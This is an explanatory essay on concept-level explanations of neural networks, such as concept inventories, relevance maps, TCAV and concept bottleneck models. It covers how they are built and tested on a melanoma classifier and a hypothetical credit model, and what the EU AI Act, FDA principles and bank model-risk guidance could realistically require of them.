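# What regulators could realistically demand from concept-level model explanations

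## Concept-level explanations and who asks for them

A concept-level explanation describes which human-recognisable things a machine-learning model has learned to detect and how much each contributed to a given output. It is one branch of explainable AI, the research field that tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people. Much of the field exists because of neural networks, which consist of thousands or millions of simple computing units called neurons. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the outputs match the examples well enough, and no engineer assigns a job to any single neuron. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an aeroplane, whose designers know what each wing and wheel is for.

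Most explanation methods describe an output in terms of the raw input, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a loan application. Newer methods use concepts, which are human-recognisable properties, such as "ragged border" or "recent missed payments", that part of a model responds to. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) present *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* as the first systematic review of these methods. The earliest papers it covers are from 2017.

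### A skin classifier and a credit model

Dreyer and colleagues applied their method to a network that sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and everything else. The usual way to explain why the network labelled a photograph "melanoma" is a heat map, which colours each pixel by how much it pushed the network towards that label. If the colour gathers at the edge of the lesion, a dermatologist can tell that the evidence lay there, but not whether the network responded to a ragged outline, dark pigment or a ruler lying against the skin. Poeta and colleagues make the general point that knowing which parts of an image influenced a network may not be enough to explain what it detected there.

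A concept inventory addresses the gap by listing the concepts found in a model, each with the component that encodes it, some example inputs and a label. To build one for the skin classifier, Dreyer and colleagues began with the ABCDE rule, a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving), and turned it into properties that a photograph can show. "Border" became a ragged border and "colour" became a blue-white veil. Since one photograph cannot show change over time, they replaced "evolving" with a crusty surface. They then searched the network for units that respond to these properties and found several, including units for the blue-white veil and for irregular streaks.

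They also found units that respond to spurious concepts, meaning concepts the model uses that should not bear on the decision. One unit responds to measurement scales, another to blue plasters and a third to reddened skin. In all, the researchers tied 40 of the 512 units in the layer they examined to artefacts of this kind. Their method also sets aside for human review any unit that matches neither the expected concepts nor the known spurious ones. An inventory of concepts therefore normally leaves some units unmatched, and their number matters a good deal to anyone who wants to rely on the inventory.

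A model can encode a concept but hardly use it. A relevance map shows how much each concept, and each part of the input, contributed to one output. Dreyer and colleagues took the highest relevance that each unit reached across the test photographs to see which concepts the skin classifier relied on. Red skin and plasters counted heavily towards "not melanoma". The measurement scale counted slightly more towards "melanoma", presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. The plaster result is more alarming than the scale result, since a real melanoma photographed beside a plaster could be classified as harmless.

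Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network. (The case is hypothetical, because Dreyer and colleagues ran their experiments on image models only.) The inputs already have names, such as income, outstanding debt and the payment record on each account, so an explanation by input features is easier to read than a heat map on a photograph. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, describes the usual tools. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features. LIME re-runs the model on slightly altered versions of the application and fits a simpler model to the results. In the paper's example from insurance supervisors, a driver learns that driving history had a 40% influence on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%.

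A concept inventory could also show which concepts a network builds from its input columns. The network might combine two dozen columns covering different accounts and months into "recent missed payments", though none of them would look important alone. It might also combine columns that each look harmless into something close to "lives in a poor district", which an auditor reading a list of feature scores could easily miss. The inventory would list both concepts and the units that represent them, and the relevance map for one refused applicant would show how far each concept had lowered the score.

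Poeta and colleagues distinguish concepts that people define in advance, which usually require annotated examples, from clusters that an algorithm finds inside the network and that a person or another model must name afterwards. The labels deserve some suspicion in both cases, because somebody has to choose them. A list drawn up in advance can leave out concepts its writers didn't think of, and a discovered cluster may have no tidy name.

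### Whole models and single outputs

A global explanation, such as a concept inventory, describes how a model behaves in general, while a local explanation, such as a relevance map, accounts for one output. An analyst can also pool many relevance maps into a general picture, as Dreyer and colleagues did with the skin photographs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. But a regulator who investigates a complaint needs the local explanation too.

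The inventory and the map, as described so far, are also after-the-fact (or "post-hoc") explanations, computed for a finished model that was not built to be readable. The alternative is to build a readable model from the start. The standard example is a decision tree, whose if-then rules a reader can follow from input to output. A concept bottleneck model applies the idea to neural networks by predicting named concepts first and using only those to produce its output. A bottleneck version of the skin classifier would score "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", then predict melanoma from those scores. Poeta and colleagues call such models transparent "at least to some extent", and the qualification is fair. A reader can see how the concept scores lead to the diagnosis, but not how the pixels lead to a score for "ragged border", because an ordinary neural network still computes that step.

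An after-the-fact explanation is a separate computation about the model's own, and it can be wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list known problems, including explanations that misstate how the model decided, explanations that change drastically after a small change in the input, and the lack of any universally accepted measure of correctness. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Stability is the degree to which it stays the same under changes that should not matter. Coverage is the share of the model's decision-relevant computation that the labelled concepts account for. A common test of faithfulness is ablation, which means switching off a component to see how the output changes. If the "ruler" unit drives a diagnosis, switching it off should change the diagnosis.

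### Three people with different questions

The assessor asks whether the model is sound. An assessor is anyone outside the development team who judges the evidence, such as a regulator, an auditor, a bank's validation staff, or a notified body, which is a private organisation that an EU state designates to assess products before sale. Bank validators review conceptual soundness, which is whether a model's design and assumptions are justified for its purpose. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US banking agencies, includes data selection and key modelling choices in that review. It also accepts that for some models "interpretability measures" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. Neural networks are an obvious candidate because they offer little theory to evaluate. An assessor cares about all the cases the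 model will meet, so discovering a "ruler" unit would matter more than explaining any single photograph.

A dermatologist or a loan officer has the narrower problem of deciding whether to rely on a single output. The US FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles written with Canadian and British regulators, describes information about how a device reaches its output as valuable because it helps people assess that output critically when making decisions about care. Similarly, the EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it professionally, and under *Recital 72* providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work. A relevance map that gave most of the weight to a measurement scale would give a dermatologist good reason to distrust that diagnosis, but an inventory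 of 512 units would be useless in a short appointment.

The affected person wants to know why they were refused. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that without an explanation people cannot detect an error, recognise discrimination or challenge the result. The paper cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case before the EU's Court of Justice. An algorithm had rated a woman financially unreliable when she sought credit for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain, citing trade secrets among other defences. The court required it to explain intelligibly the procedure and principles behind her result.

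An explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant may contain very little about the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a layperson may be better served by a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the outcome. For example, the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. A concept such as "recent missed payments" could also help the applicant, provided the bank can trace it to the entries behind it, because she could then dispute any entry that is wrong.

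So an explanation can satisfy one of these people and fail the other two. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that most existing requirements in finance do not distinguish between audiences, so a firm has to guess which one its explanation should address.

### What it means to demand an explanation

Official texts on explanation differ greatly in legal force. A statute binds everyone it covers, and a breach can lead to penalties or a lawsuit. The AI Act has this force, although it is strictly an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It gives certain people the right to obtain from a deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision about them, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. In the United States, some sector-specific laws already require explanations, for instance in credit decisions, as the law firm Wiley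 points out in *Can AI Explain Itself?* Statutes tend to use broad terms such as "clear and meaningful", which an engineer cannot test a system against directly.

Legislatures often leave the detail to binding rules that an authority makes under the statute. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the AI Act lets the Commission, under certain conditions, adopt implementing acts that set common specifications for high-risk systems. Such a rule could in principle name a test that an explanation has to pass.

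European standards bodies draft harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, turning legal requirements into technical specifications. A firm may show compliance in some other way, but if it follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities. The presumption arises only after the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, and under *Article 40* of the Act it applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question.

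The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including transparency and human oversight. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one standard had been published, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Legislators gave the delay as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules, which now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI embedded in certain regulated products. Providers preparing now will face a legal duty but have no harmonised standard that specifies what a sufficient explanation contains.

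Non-binding guidance sets out what an authority regards as good practice. The FDA and its partners offer their transparency principles as "considerations". The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies state outright that their guidance contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. They add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. Ignoring the guidance may therefore still be unwise for a bank whose model later goes badly wrong.

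### One word, several official meanings

Even texts that call for explainability don't agree on what it means. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect several definitions. US regulatory agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy democracies whose AI principles many governments have endorsed, asks whether the people affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority considers how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A relevance map for a refused loan fits the US definition fairly well, but whether it meets the OECD's depends on whether the applicant can understand from it how the system reached the decision.

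"Explainability" and "interpretability" are also used in opposite ways. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings arrived there. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute that is now under revision, uses "explainability" for the mechanism and "interpretability" for the meaning of the output. A concept inventory, which describes the inside of a model, therefore counts as interpretability evidence under Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' usage and as explainability evidence under NIST's. A procurement officer who asks a supplier for "an interpretable model" without defining the term could get evidence about either the model's inner workings or the meaning of its output.

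Fraunhofer HHI, the institute behind the skin-lesion work, says on its *SemanticLens* page that understanding the role of each component is necessary for compliance with regulations such as the AI Act in safety-critical applications. That claim needs checking against what the rules require and what the methods can deliver. Could a concept inventory and a relevance map meet the transparency duties in medical device rules, the AI Act and bank model risk guidance? How would a regulator have to word the requirement so that a provider can satisfy it and an assessor can verify compliance?

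## How concept inventories and relevance maps are made

With SemanticLens, a method developed by Dreyer and colleagues, an analyst builds a concept inventory by choosing which components of a network to describe, collecting the inputs that strongly activate each one, and labelling the components with the help of a second model. To see how the network uses these concepts, the analyst then computes how much each component contributed to an output and sorts the components into valid, spurious and unexplained. Every step leaves room for judgement, so two competent analysts could produce rather different inventories of the same network.

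### Choosing the components

An image network processes a picture in layers, each typically made up of channels. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in the picture. Dreyer and colleagues treat each channel as one unit. This keeps the inventory simple, because units are easy to count and an engineer can switch one off to see what happens.

A unit may respond to several unrelated things. In one popular classifier of everyday photographs, Dreyer and colleagues found a unit for a spotted texture that helps the network recognise both burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers, a breed of dog. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), an extension of SemanticLens, cites FALCON, an earlier labelling method under which only about 20% of neurons met the criteria for being explainable. A concept can also occupy many units. In the last layer of a better-trained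 version of the same classifier, 146 of the 2,048 units matched the label "dog".

Some researchers describe directions, which are weighted combinations of units, instead of single units because directions may separate concepts more cleanly. An analyst has to find the directions first, for example with a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activity into simpler parts). *Contrastive Semantic Projection* notes that this complicates the work and adds settings to tune.

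The analyst must also pick a layer. Early layers represent relatively more colours and textures, and later ones more objects and animals. Dreyer and colleagues audited the skin classifier at its second-to-last layer, where the concepts are closest to the diagnosis. An inventory of that layer shows little about how earlier layers produced those concepts.

A provider can make a network's concepts easier to inventory by planning for it before training starts. Dreyer and colleagues trained several networks with a sparsity penalty, which discourages units from being active unless they are needed. On their measure of how far units mix different meanings, one network's score fell from 91.5% to 67.0%, while another's fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%. They used the same kind of penalty to train the skin classifier, their best-known example, so it may be easier to read than a medical network whose developers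 never planned for an inventory.

### Collecting the inputs that excite each unit

To learn what a unit responds to, the analyst runs images through the network and keeps those that activate the unit most. Dreyer and colleagues kept 30 per unit for everyday photographs and 20 for skin lesions, since their skin test set held only 2,533 images. They then cropped each image to the part relevant to the unit to remove irrelevant background.

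An analyst can also generate artificial images that activate the unit as strongly as possible. Dreyer and colleagues preferred real images because artificial ones often look unlike anything in the training data. But an inventory made from real images depends on which images are in the collection. If none of them shows a tattoo, for instance, nobody will discover that a unit responds to tattoos. An assessor therefore needs to know which images went into the inventory.

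Images to illustrate a unit can be chosen by how strongly they activate it or by its relevance, meaning how much it contributed to the output. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue for relevance in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They looked at units in an image classifier that respond to watermarks. The images that activated them most strongly suggested that the units detect white strokes in general. The images with the highest relevance showed that the network used the units mainly for white strokes in written characters.

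In another example, four units all respond to buttons. When the image shows a remote control, the two units for round buttons count in favour of "remote control", while a unit for keyboard layouts counts against it. For a laptop, the signs are nearly reversed. An analyst who looked only at what activates these units might merge them into one "button" concept and lose the distinction the network relies on. SemanticLens nevertheless selects its examples by activation and uses relevance later.

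### Labelling the units with a second model

Looking through 20 crops for each of 2,048 units is tedious, so SemanticLens uses a second network, such as CLIP, to convert pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Because a picture and a fitting description of it get similar embeddings, the analyst can use them to compare a unit's example images with a written label.

Suppose that unit k has n example crops, x₁ to xₙ, and that F(x) is the embedding of a crop. The unit's own embedding is the mean:

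v(k) = [F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(xₙ)] / n

Averaging suppresses whatever the crops do not share. If all 20 show a blue-white veil but the surrounding skin varies, the veil dominates the mean. The analyst then compares this mean with the embedding of a candidate label, using cosine similarity:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. A label goes into a template such as "an image of a close up of …", and even an empty template resembles most pictures a little. SemanticLens therefore subtracts a null baseline. If t(c) is the embedding of the template with concept c filled in, and t(∅) the embedding of the empty template, the alignment score is:

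a(k, c) = s(t(c), v(k)) − s(t(∅), v(k))

In an invented example, a unit has a similarity of 0.31 to "blue-white veil" and 0.25 to the empty template, which gives a score of 0.06. The unit takes the label with the highest score, or no label if every score falls below a threshold. Dreyer and colleagues set the threshold at 0.025 in one experiment and 0.01 in another. Lowering the threshold increases the number of labelled units, and so the reported coverage, without adding to what is known about the network.

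Dreyer and colleagues tested the labels by generating 40 pictures of each concept and measuring how strongly a unit responded to the pictures that matched its label. A score of 1 means the unit responded more strongly to those pictures than to the pictures for any other label, and 0 means it responded less strongly to them than to any others. For VGG-16, an older but still common image network, SemanticLens scored 0.635 when the labels came from a list of 1,000 everyday categories. Random labels scored 0.179, and two rival methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, scored 0.700 and 0.694. With a longer list that included textures and colours, SemanticLens dropped to 0.394, against 0.493 for CLIP-Dissect. On a list rich in object parts, SemanticLens did best of the three, with 0.508.

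The labels are far better than chance, but an assessor shouldn't rely on any single label without checking it. The skin classifier is also a VGG-16, and the image generator used in this test wasn't available for skin lesions.

The second model can introduce its own errors. Dreyer and colleagues warn that SemanticLens works less well if that model has too little knowledge of the subject or relies on spurious correlations. For the skin classifier, they used WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. The example images can also mislead. If most of the crops for a "ragged border" unit also contain hair, the unit could be labelled "hair". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* aims to reduce this problem by comparing the images that strongly activate a unit with contrasting ones before assigning a label.

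A bank would probably get stuck at this step. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that very specialised fields may have no suitable second model, and tabular account data seems to be one such field. The bank's analysts could still read the 20 loan applications that activate a unit most. This would be slow but would avoid an automatic labeller's mistakes.

### Tracing one output back to its concepts

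Relevance maps come from a different calculation, which starts at the output and works backwards. The basic technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, gives each unit a share of the output and passes that share down to the unit's inputs in proportion to what each put in. Let z(ij) be the contribution of input i to unit j, which is the input's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. Let z(j) be the sum of all contributions to unit j, and R(j) the relevance the unit holds. Then input i gets:

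R(i←j) = [z(ij) / z(j)] × R(j)

An input that feeds several units adds up what it gets from each.

An invented skin classifier gives a photograph a melanoma score of 3. The "blue-white veil" unit accounts for 2 of this and the "ruler" unit for 1. The photograph has three patches: the centre of the lesion, its edge, and a corner where a ruler lies. Each unit's relevance is split among the patches in proportion to the input they give it. The veil unit gets 3 from the centre and 1 from the edge, so its relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 and 0.5. The ruler unit gets 1 from the edge and 4 from the corner, so its relevance of 1 splits into 0.2 and 0.8.

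| Patch | Through "blue-white veil" | Through "ruler" | Ordinary heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of lesion | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Edge of lesion | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Corner | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

An ordinary heat map contains only the last column. A dermatologist would see 0.7 at the edge of the lesion but could not tell that some of it came from the ruler. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced, recovers the two middle columns. It repeats the backward calculation for one concept at a time and blocks the relevance that would flow through the other units in that layer. The sum of each middle column is that concept's contribution to the output.

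The totals match at every stage because the rule only divides up existing relevance. This property, called conservation, makes arithmetic mistakes easy to find. It doesn't show that the map is faithful, since the totals would still match if proportional division were a poor guide to how the network behaves. Real networks also need modified versions of the rule. Dreyer and colleagues combine several, so a provider who files relevance maps should name the version that produced them.

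Achtibat and colleagues use a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it to show that a relevant concept may not be necessary. The relevance map showed that units for the watermark contributed to the label "safe". They then switched off the 20 most relevant of these units, one after another. The watermark was not decisive, so the network evidently had other evidence for the label. A high relevance score therefore means that a concept contributed to this output, but an ablation is needed to show whether the output depended on it.

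Making one map takes little computing, about as much as a single backward pass through the network, and Achtibat and colleagues say the method works on almost any model without retraining. They also tried it on time series, which is encouraging for banks with monthly payment records. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were an exception when Dreyer and colleagues wrote, and for these they used a rougher approximation to locate concepts in the picture.

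### Sorting concepts into valid, spurious and unexplained

For the last step, the analyst writes a list of concepts the network ought to use and a list of those it should ignore. Each unit then gets two scores, using the alignment score a(k, c) from the labelling step:

a_valid(k) = the highest a(k, c) for any concept c on the valid list

a_spurious(k) = the highest a(k, c) for any concept c on the spurious list

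Ideally, every unit that matters to the output has a valid score above zero and a spurious score below zero. A spurious score above zero is a warning. A person reviews units that match neither list.

The preprint's abstract describes SemanticLens as "operating without human input". Fraunhofer HHI's project page now says "minimal human input", which is more accurate because people write both lists. Their judgements can be debatable. In an audit of an everyday image classifier, Dreyer and colleagues listed "running through snow" as valid for a red fox but treated snow as a spurious or background feature for a shovel. The lists for the skin classifier put "vascular skin" under spurious and "vascular lesion" under other skin conditions, so the second model has to distinguish two very similar phrases. An assessor can check such lists without understanding neural networks, and a dermatologist may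 do it better than an engineer.

Whether a concept is spurious can also depend on the output. Achtibat and colleagues found a unit that responds to watermarks in several categories of photograph, but the network also uses it to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. A provider who removed the unit to fix the watermark problem might make the network worse at recognising pumas.

Dreyer and colleagues illustrate the sorting with the category "ox" in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They audited ResNet50v2, a widely used classifier. Some of its units matched valid concepts such as curved horns and short, rough fur, but several important ones matched nothing on the initial list. The example images for these units showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. Many of the ox photographs evidently show farmers at work in the fields.

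To test whether these concepts could fool the classifier, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures that contained the spurious concepts but no ox, then compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. They measured the separation by AUC, which is 1 when every real ox scores higher than every generated picture and 0.5 when the two are indistinguishable. The AUC stayed above 0.98 when pictures contained one spurious concept at a time. It dropped to 0.91 when they combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, and "ox" was among the network's five best guesses for more than half of these pictures. An assessor who tested the concepts only one at a time would have concluded that they were nearly harmless.

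The researchers repeated the audit for 26 more ImageNet categories, listing about 15 valid concepts for most of them. Every category had at least one relevant unit that matched no valid concept. For example, the network used a child as evidence for a screwdriver and a Black person as evidence for a steel drum. ImageNet classifiers are uncertified research models, and with such short lists some units were bound to match nothing. Still, the failure of all 26 categories suggests that a rule against any use of spurious concepts would be very hard to satisfy. A limit on how much they may affect the output would be more practical.

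### The melanoma audit

The skin classifier is the most relevant test for a regulator. Dreyer and colleagues trained it on photographs from the 2019 ISIC challenge, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, and it came to rely on rulers, plasters and red skin.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger, because the test set contained no melanoma photographed with a plaster or with red skin. A network that treated a plaster as proof of a harmless lesion would have been right on every test image that showed one, and the problem would have appeared only in a clinic.

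Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. One was pruning, in which they switched off the 40 units, out of 512, that they had tied to spurious concepts. The other was retraining the network after removing the photographs that contained artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts at random onto the rest, so that the presence of a plaster or ruler was no longer correlated with the diagnosis. Both repairs raised accuracy on clean test photographs, especially for melanoma, where the reported accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

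Despite this apparent modest success, the pruned network was still highly sensitive to the artefacts when the researchers put them back. They cut rulers and plasters out of real test photographs and pasted them onto clean ones, and they gave other photographs a reddish tint. Adding red colour, for example, cut the network's accuracy on non-melanoma photographs by over 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity, although the retrained network had an advantage because it had been trained on similar pasted artefacts.

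Pruning the 40 labelled units most likely did so little because other, less visible units also carry information about plasters and redness, though Dreyer and colleagues don't settle the question. Achtibat and colleagues make the general point that sets of units usually encode a concept together.

The result for red colour is also odd, because the network got more non-melanoma photographs wrong when they were tinted red. According to the relevance scores, red skin counted towards "not melanoma", so the tint should have pushed these photographs further towards the correct answer. Perhaps a tint over the whole photograph, lesion included, affects the network differently from inflamed skin around a lesion, or the relevance scores, which record only each unit's highest contribution, may be a poor guide to what happens when the colour changes. Either way, an assessor could not have predicted this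 failure from the relevance map.

The inventory was still useful because the researchers could use it to decide which artefacts to test for. But a provider who reports removing every spurious unit has not shown that the model now ignores the spurious concepts. To show that, the provider would need to test the model with the artefacts put back.

### Testing for a concept named in advance

In an older approach, the analyst chooses a concept and then tests whether the network uses it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced this technique, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The analyst collects some images that show the concept, such as a ruler, and others that don't. A simple statistical model then finds the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates the two groups. This direction is the concept activation vector. The analyst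 then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the network's output. The usual score is the share of images in a category for which the step would raise the output.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that identifies doctors in photographs. An analyst could use TCAV to test whether the concept "woman" affects the result, even though no single pixel or region represents it. A set of example images is enough to define the concept, so the developers don't need to have considered it during training.

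This suits a regulator who already knows which concepts to worry about. A medical device authority could require every provider of a skin classifier to test for rulers, plasters and pen marks, and could even supply the images. A bank could similarly test for "lives in a poor district" using two sets of loan applications, without needing a second model to label anything.

Dreyer and colleagues point out two limitations of TCAV. First, it measures how sensitive the output is to a concept, not how much the concept contributed. A network may be very sensitive to rulers, but if a photograph contains no ruler, rulers did not contribute to that diagnosis. A later version of the method addresses this by estimating contributions to single outputs. More seriously, TCAV provides no information about concepts that nobody thought to test. A skin classifier could pass tests for rulers, plasters and pen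 marks and still depend on the lighting in one hospital. SemanticLens at least shows the analyst which units remain unexplained.

The two approaches work well together. Dreyer and colleagues used concept activation vectors to locate the rulers and plasters that they cut out for their tests. The more recent *ICON decomposition* (2026) audits multiple concepts together to reveal the shortcuts a network relies on.

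### Building the concepts in

A concept bottleneck model reaches its output only through named concepts, so much of this work is unnecessary. Its developers usually train it on images that people have labeled with concepts, such as "ragged border: yes" or "blue-white veil: no". If a dermatologist thinks the model has mistaken a shadow for a blue-white veil, she can set that concept's score to zero and see how the diagnosis changes.

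The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that an after-the-fact explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, the user can't tell which ones.

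Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data has meaningful columns, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules that uses a defendant's age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether they will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

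Achtibat and colleagues reply that readable models need special designs, data and labels or training methods, and do not help with the ordinary networks already in wide use. This is a fair practical point but a weaker answer to Rudin, who asks whether those networks should make high-stakes decisions at all.

The fidelity argument proves less than it seems to, because it works best against methods such as LIME, which approximate a complex model with a simple one. A relevance map omits most of the computation, but what it includes can still be accurate. A map that correctly attributed a third of the melanoma score to the ruler would be useful even if it explained nothing else, though someone would still have to verify that the map was correct.

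Bottleneck models need the annotated data that Poeta and colleagues mention, which is expensive in medicine because specialists would have to label thousands of images. The models also cannot use a sign of disease that is missing from their list of concepts. Their concept scores can carry information about the diagnosis beyond what the concepts' names suggest, a fault known as concept leakage.

Some developers now try to get the benefits of a concept bottleneck without training a model from scratch. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a way to add one to an existing medical imaging model, using concepts taken from radiology reports or structured annotations. Developers then adjust individual concepts to find out which are missing, weak or spurious. Because the procedure involves further training, it produces a new model, and a provider could not simply reuse the old model's test results.

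Rudin's argument applies much more strongly to the bank than to the skin clinic, because the bank's input columns already have names. A bank that chooses a neural network over a readable scorecard should be able to say what it gains. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A milder alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. An assessor could check that figure without relying on any explanation of the black box.

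## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A provider who keeps a black-box model needs to show that its explanation is accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) separates an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it, and argues that a check is useful only if it could refute the explanation. Asking a dermatologist whether a relevance map looks sensible does not meet that condition, because a network can produce a sensible-looking map while working quite differently from what the map suggests.

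A developer can run five tests before filing anything.

| Test | What the developer measures | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | Whether a unit responds to its labelled concept in new inputs | The unit misses many examples of the concept, or responds to much else |
| Ablation | How far the output falls after switching off a unit | The fall differs greatly from the unit's relevance, or random units matter just as much |
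| Coverage | The share of relevance that falls on labelled concepts | A large share falls on unlabelled ones |
| Stability | How far the explanation changes after a rerun or a harmless change | Labels or rankings change although the output does not |
| Randomised control | The explanation of a network with scrambled weights | It looks much like the original, or scores about as well |

None of these tests has a generally accepted pass mark. The best substitute is to compare the explanation's score with that of a random explanation. If it scores no better, it has failed, however high the score.

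### Label accuracy

The developer tests the labels first, because the other results mean little if the unit labeled "ruler" responds to something else. The developer collects photographs, has people mark which ones show a ruler, and records which ones activate the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, stress that these photographs must differ from those used to write the labels, or the labels will look more accurate than they are.

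Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new photographs show a ruler. The unit responds strongly to 80 photographs, and 60 of those show a ruler. So 75% of the photographs that activate the unit contain a ruler, and 60% of the photographs with a ruler activate the unit. A measure called intersection over union (IoU) combines the two:

IoU = 60 / (80 + 100 − 60) = 0.5

Either percentage alone can mislead. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" scores 100% on the first percentage because it fits every picture that activates the unit, and "dog" scores 100% on the second because every dog activates the unit. The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

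Perhaps the most common check is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. They never see images that contain the concept but leave the unit inactive, so they cannot notice when a label is too general.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels. They damaged correct labels by randomly deleting half of the positive examples or by adding as many false ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests: IoU, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation also did best on units whose function the researchers already knew. Their 90% pass mark applied to the scoring methods, and nobody has established how high a label itself should score.

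Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests on artificially generated pictures favour labels that are too specific. For example, a unit that responds to any straight printed line would also respond to generated pictures of rulers, so the label "ruler" could score well. This casts some doubt on the label scores of Dreyer and colleagues, who tested SemanticLens on generated pictures. A provider should therefore test on real photographs, including many that resemble the labelled concept but don't show it.

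### Faithfulness by ablation

In the invented example from the previous section, a photograph has a melanoma score of 3. The relevance map attributes 2 to the "blue-white veil" unit and 1 to the "ruler" unit. To test this, the developer switches off one unit at a time and measures the fall in the score:

Δ(k) = f(x) − f(x with unit k switched off)

If relevance measured how much the score depends on a unit, switching off the "ruler" unit would lower the score from 3 to 2. Suppose the score falls only to 2.8. The map attributed a third of the score to the ruler unit, but removing that unit lowers the score by only 7%.

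One possible reason is that other units also detect the ruler and make up for the loss. Another is that the map overstated the ruler's contribution, since later layers don't simply add up their inputs.

The developer can investigate by editing the ruler out of the photograph. If the score falls by about 1, the diagnosis did depend on the ruler, and the inventory missed some of the units that detect it. If the score again falls by 0.2, the map probably overstated the ruler's importance. Editing can leave traces that affect the network, so the developer should also edit out a similar patch of plain skin and compare the results.

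In the first case, the provider has to fix a ruler problem that is larger than the single unit suggests. In the second, the model may be fine, but the provider shouldn't file the map as evidence of what the diagnosis depended on. In both cases, the filing should include the ablation result beside the relevance score and state whether "switched off" meant setting the unit to zero or to its average value, because the two methods can give different results.

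One photograph is weak evidence, but with several hundred the developer can check whether removing units with high relevance causes large falls in the model's output, and whether those falls are larger than when random units are removed. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a careful version of this control that compares the top concepts with an equal number of randomly chosen ones that also contributed positively. It also reverses the test by keeping the top concepts and removing everything else. On a collection of bird photographs, the model was right 76.46% of the time with all its concepts and equally often with only the top five for each image. The result is impressive, but this model was built around concepts, and an ordinary network might do much worse.

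Developers can also swap concepts instead of removing them. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, replaces one input's concept values with another's and checks whether the prediction changes to match. For the skin classifier, giving a harmless mole the concept values of a melanoma should produce a melanoma diagnosis. If it doesn't, the network is using information that the concepts leave out.

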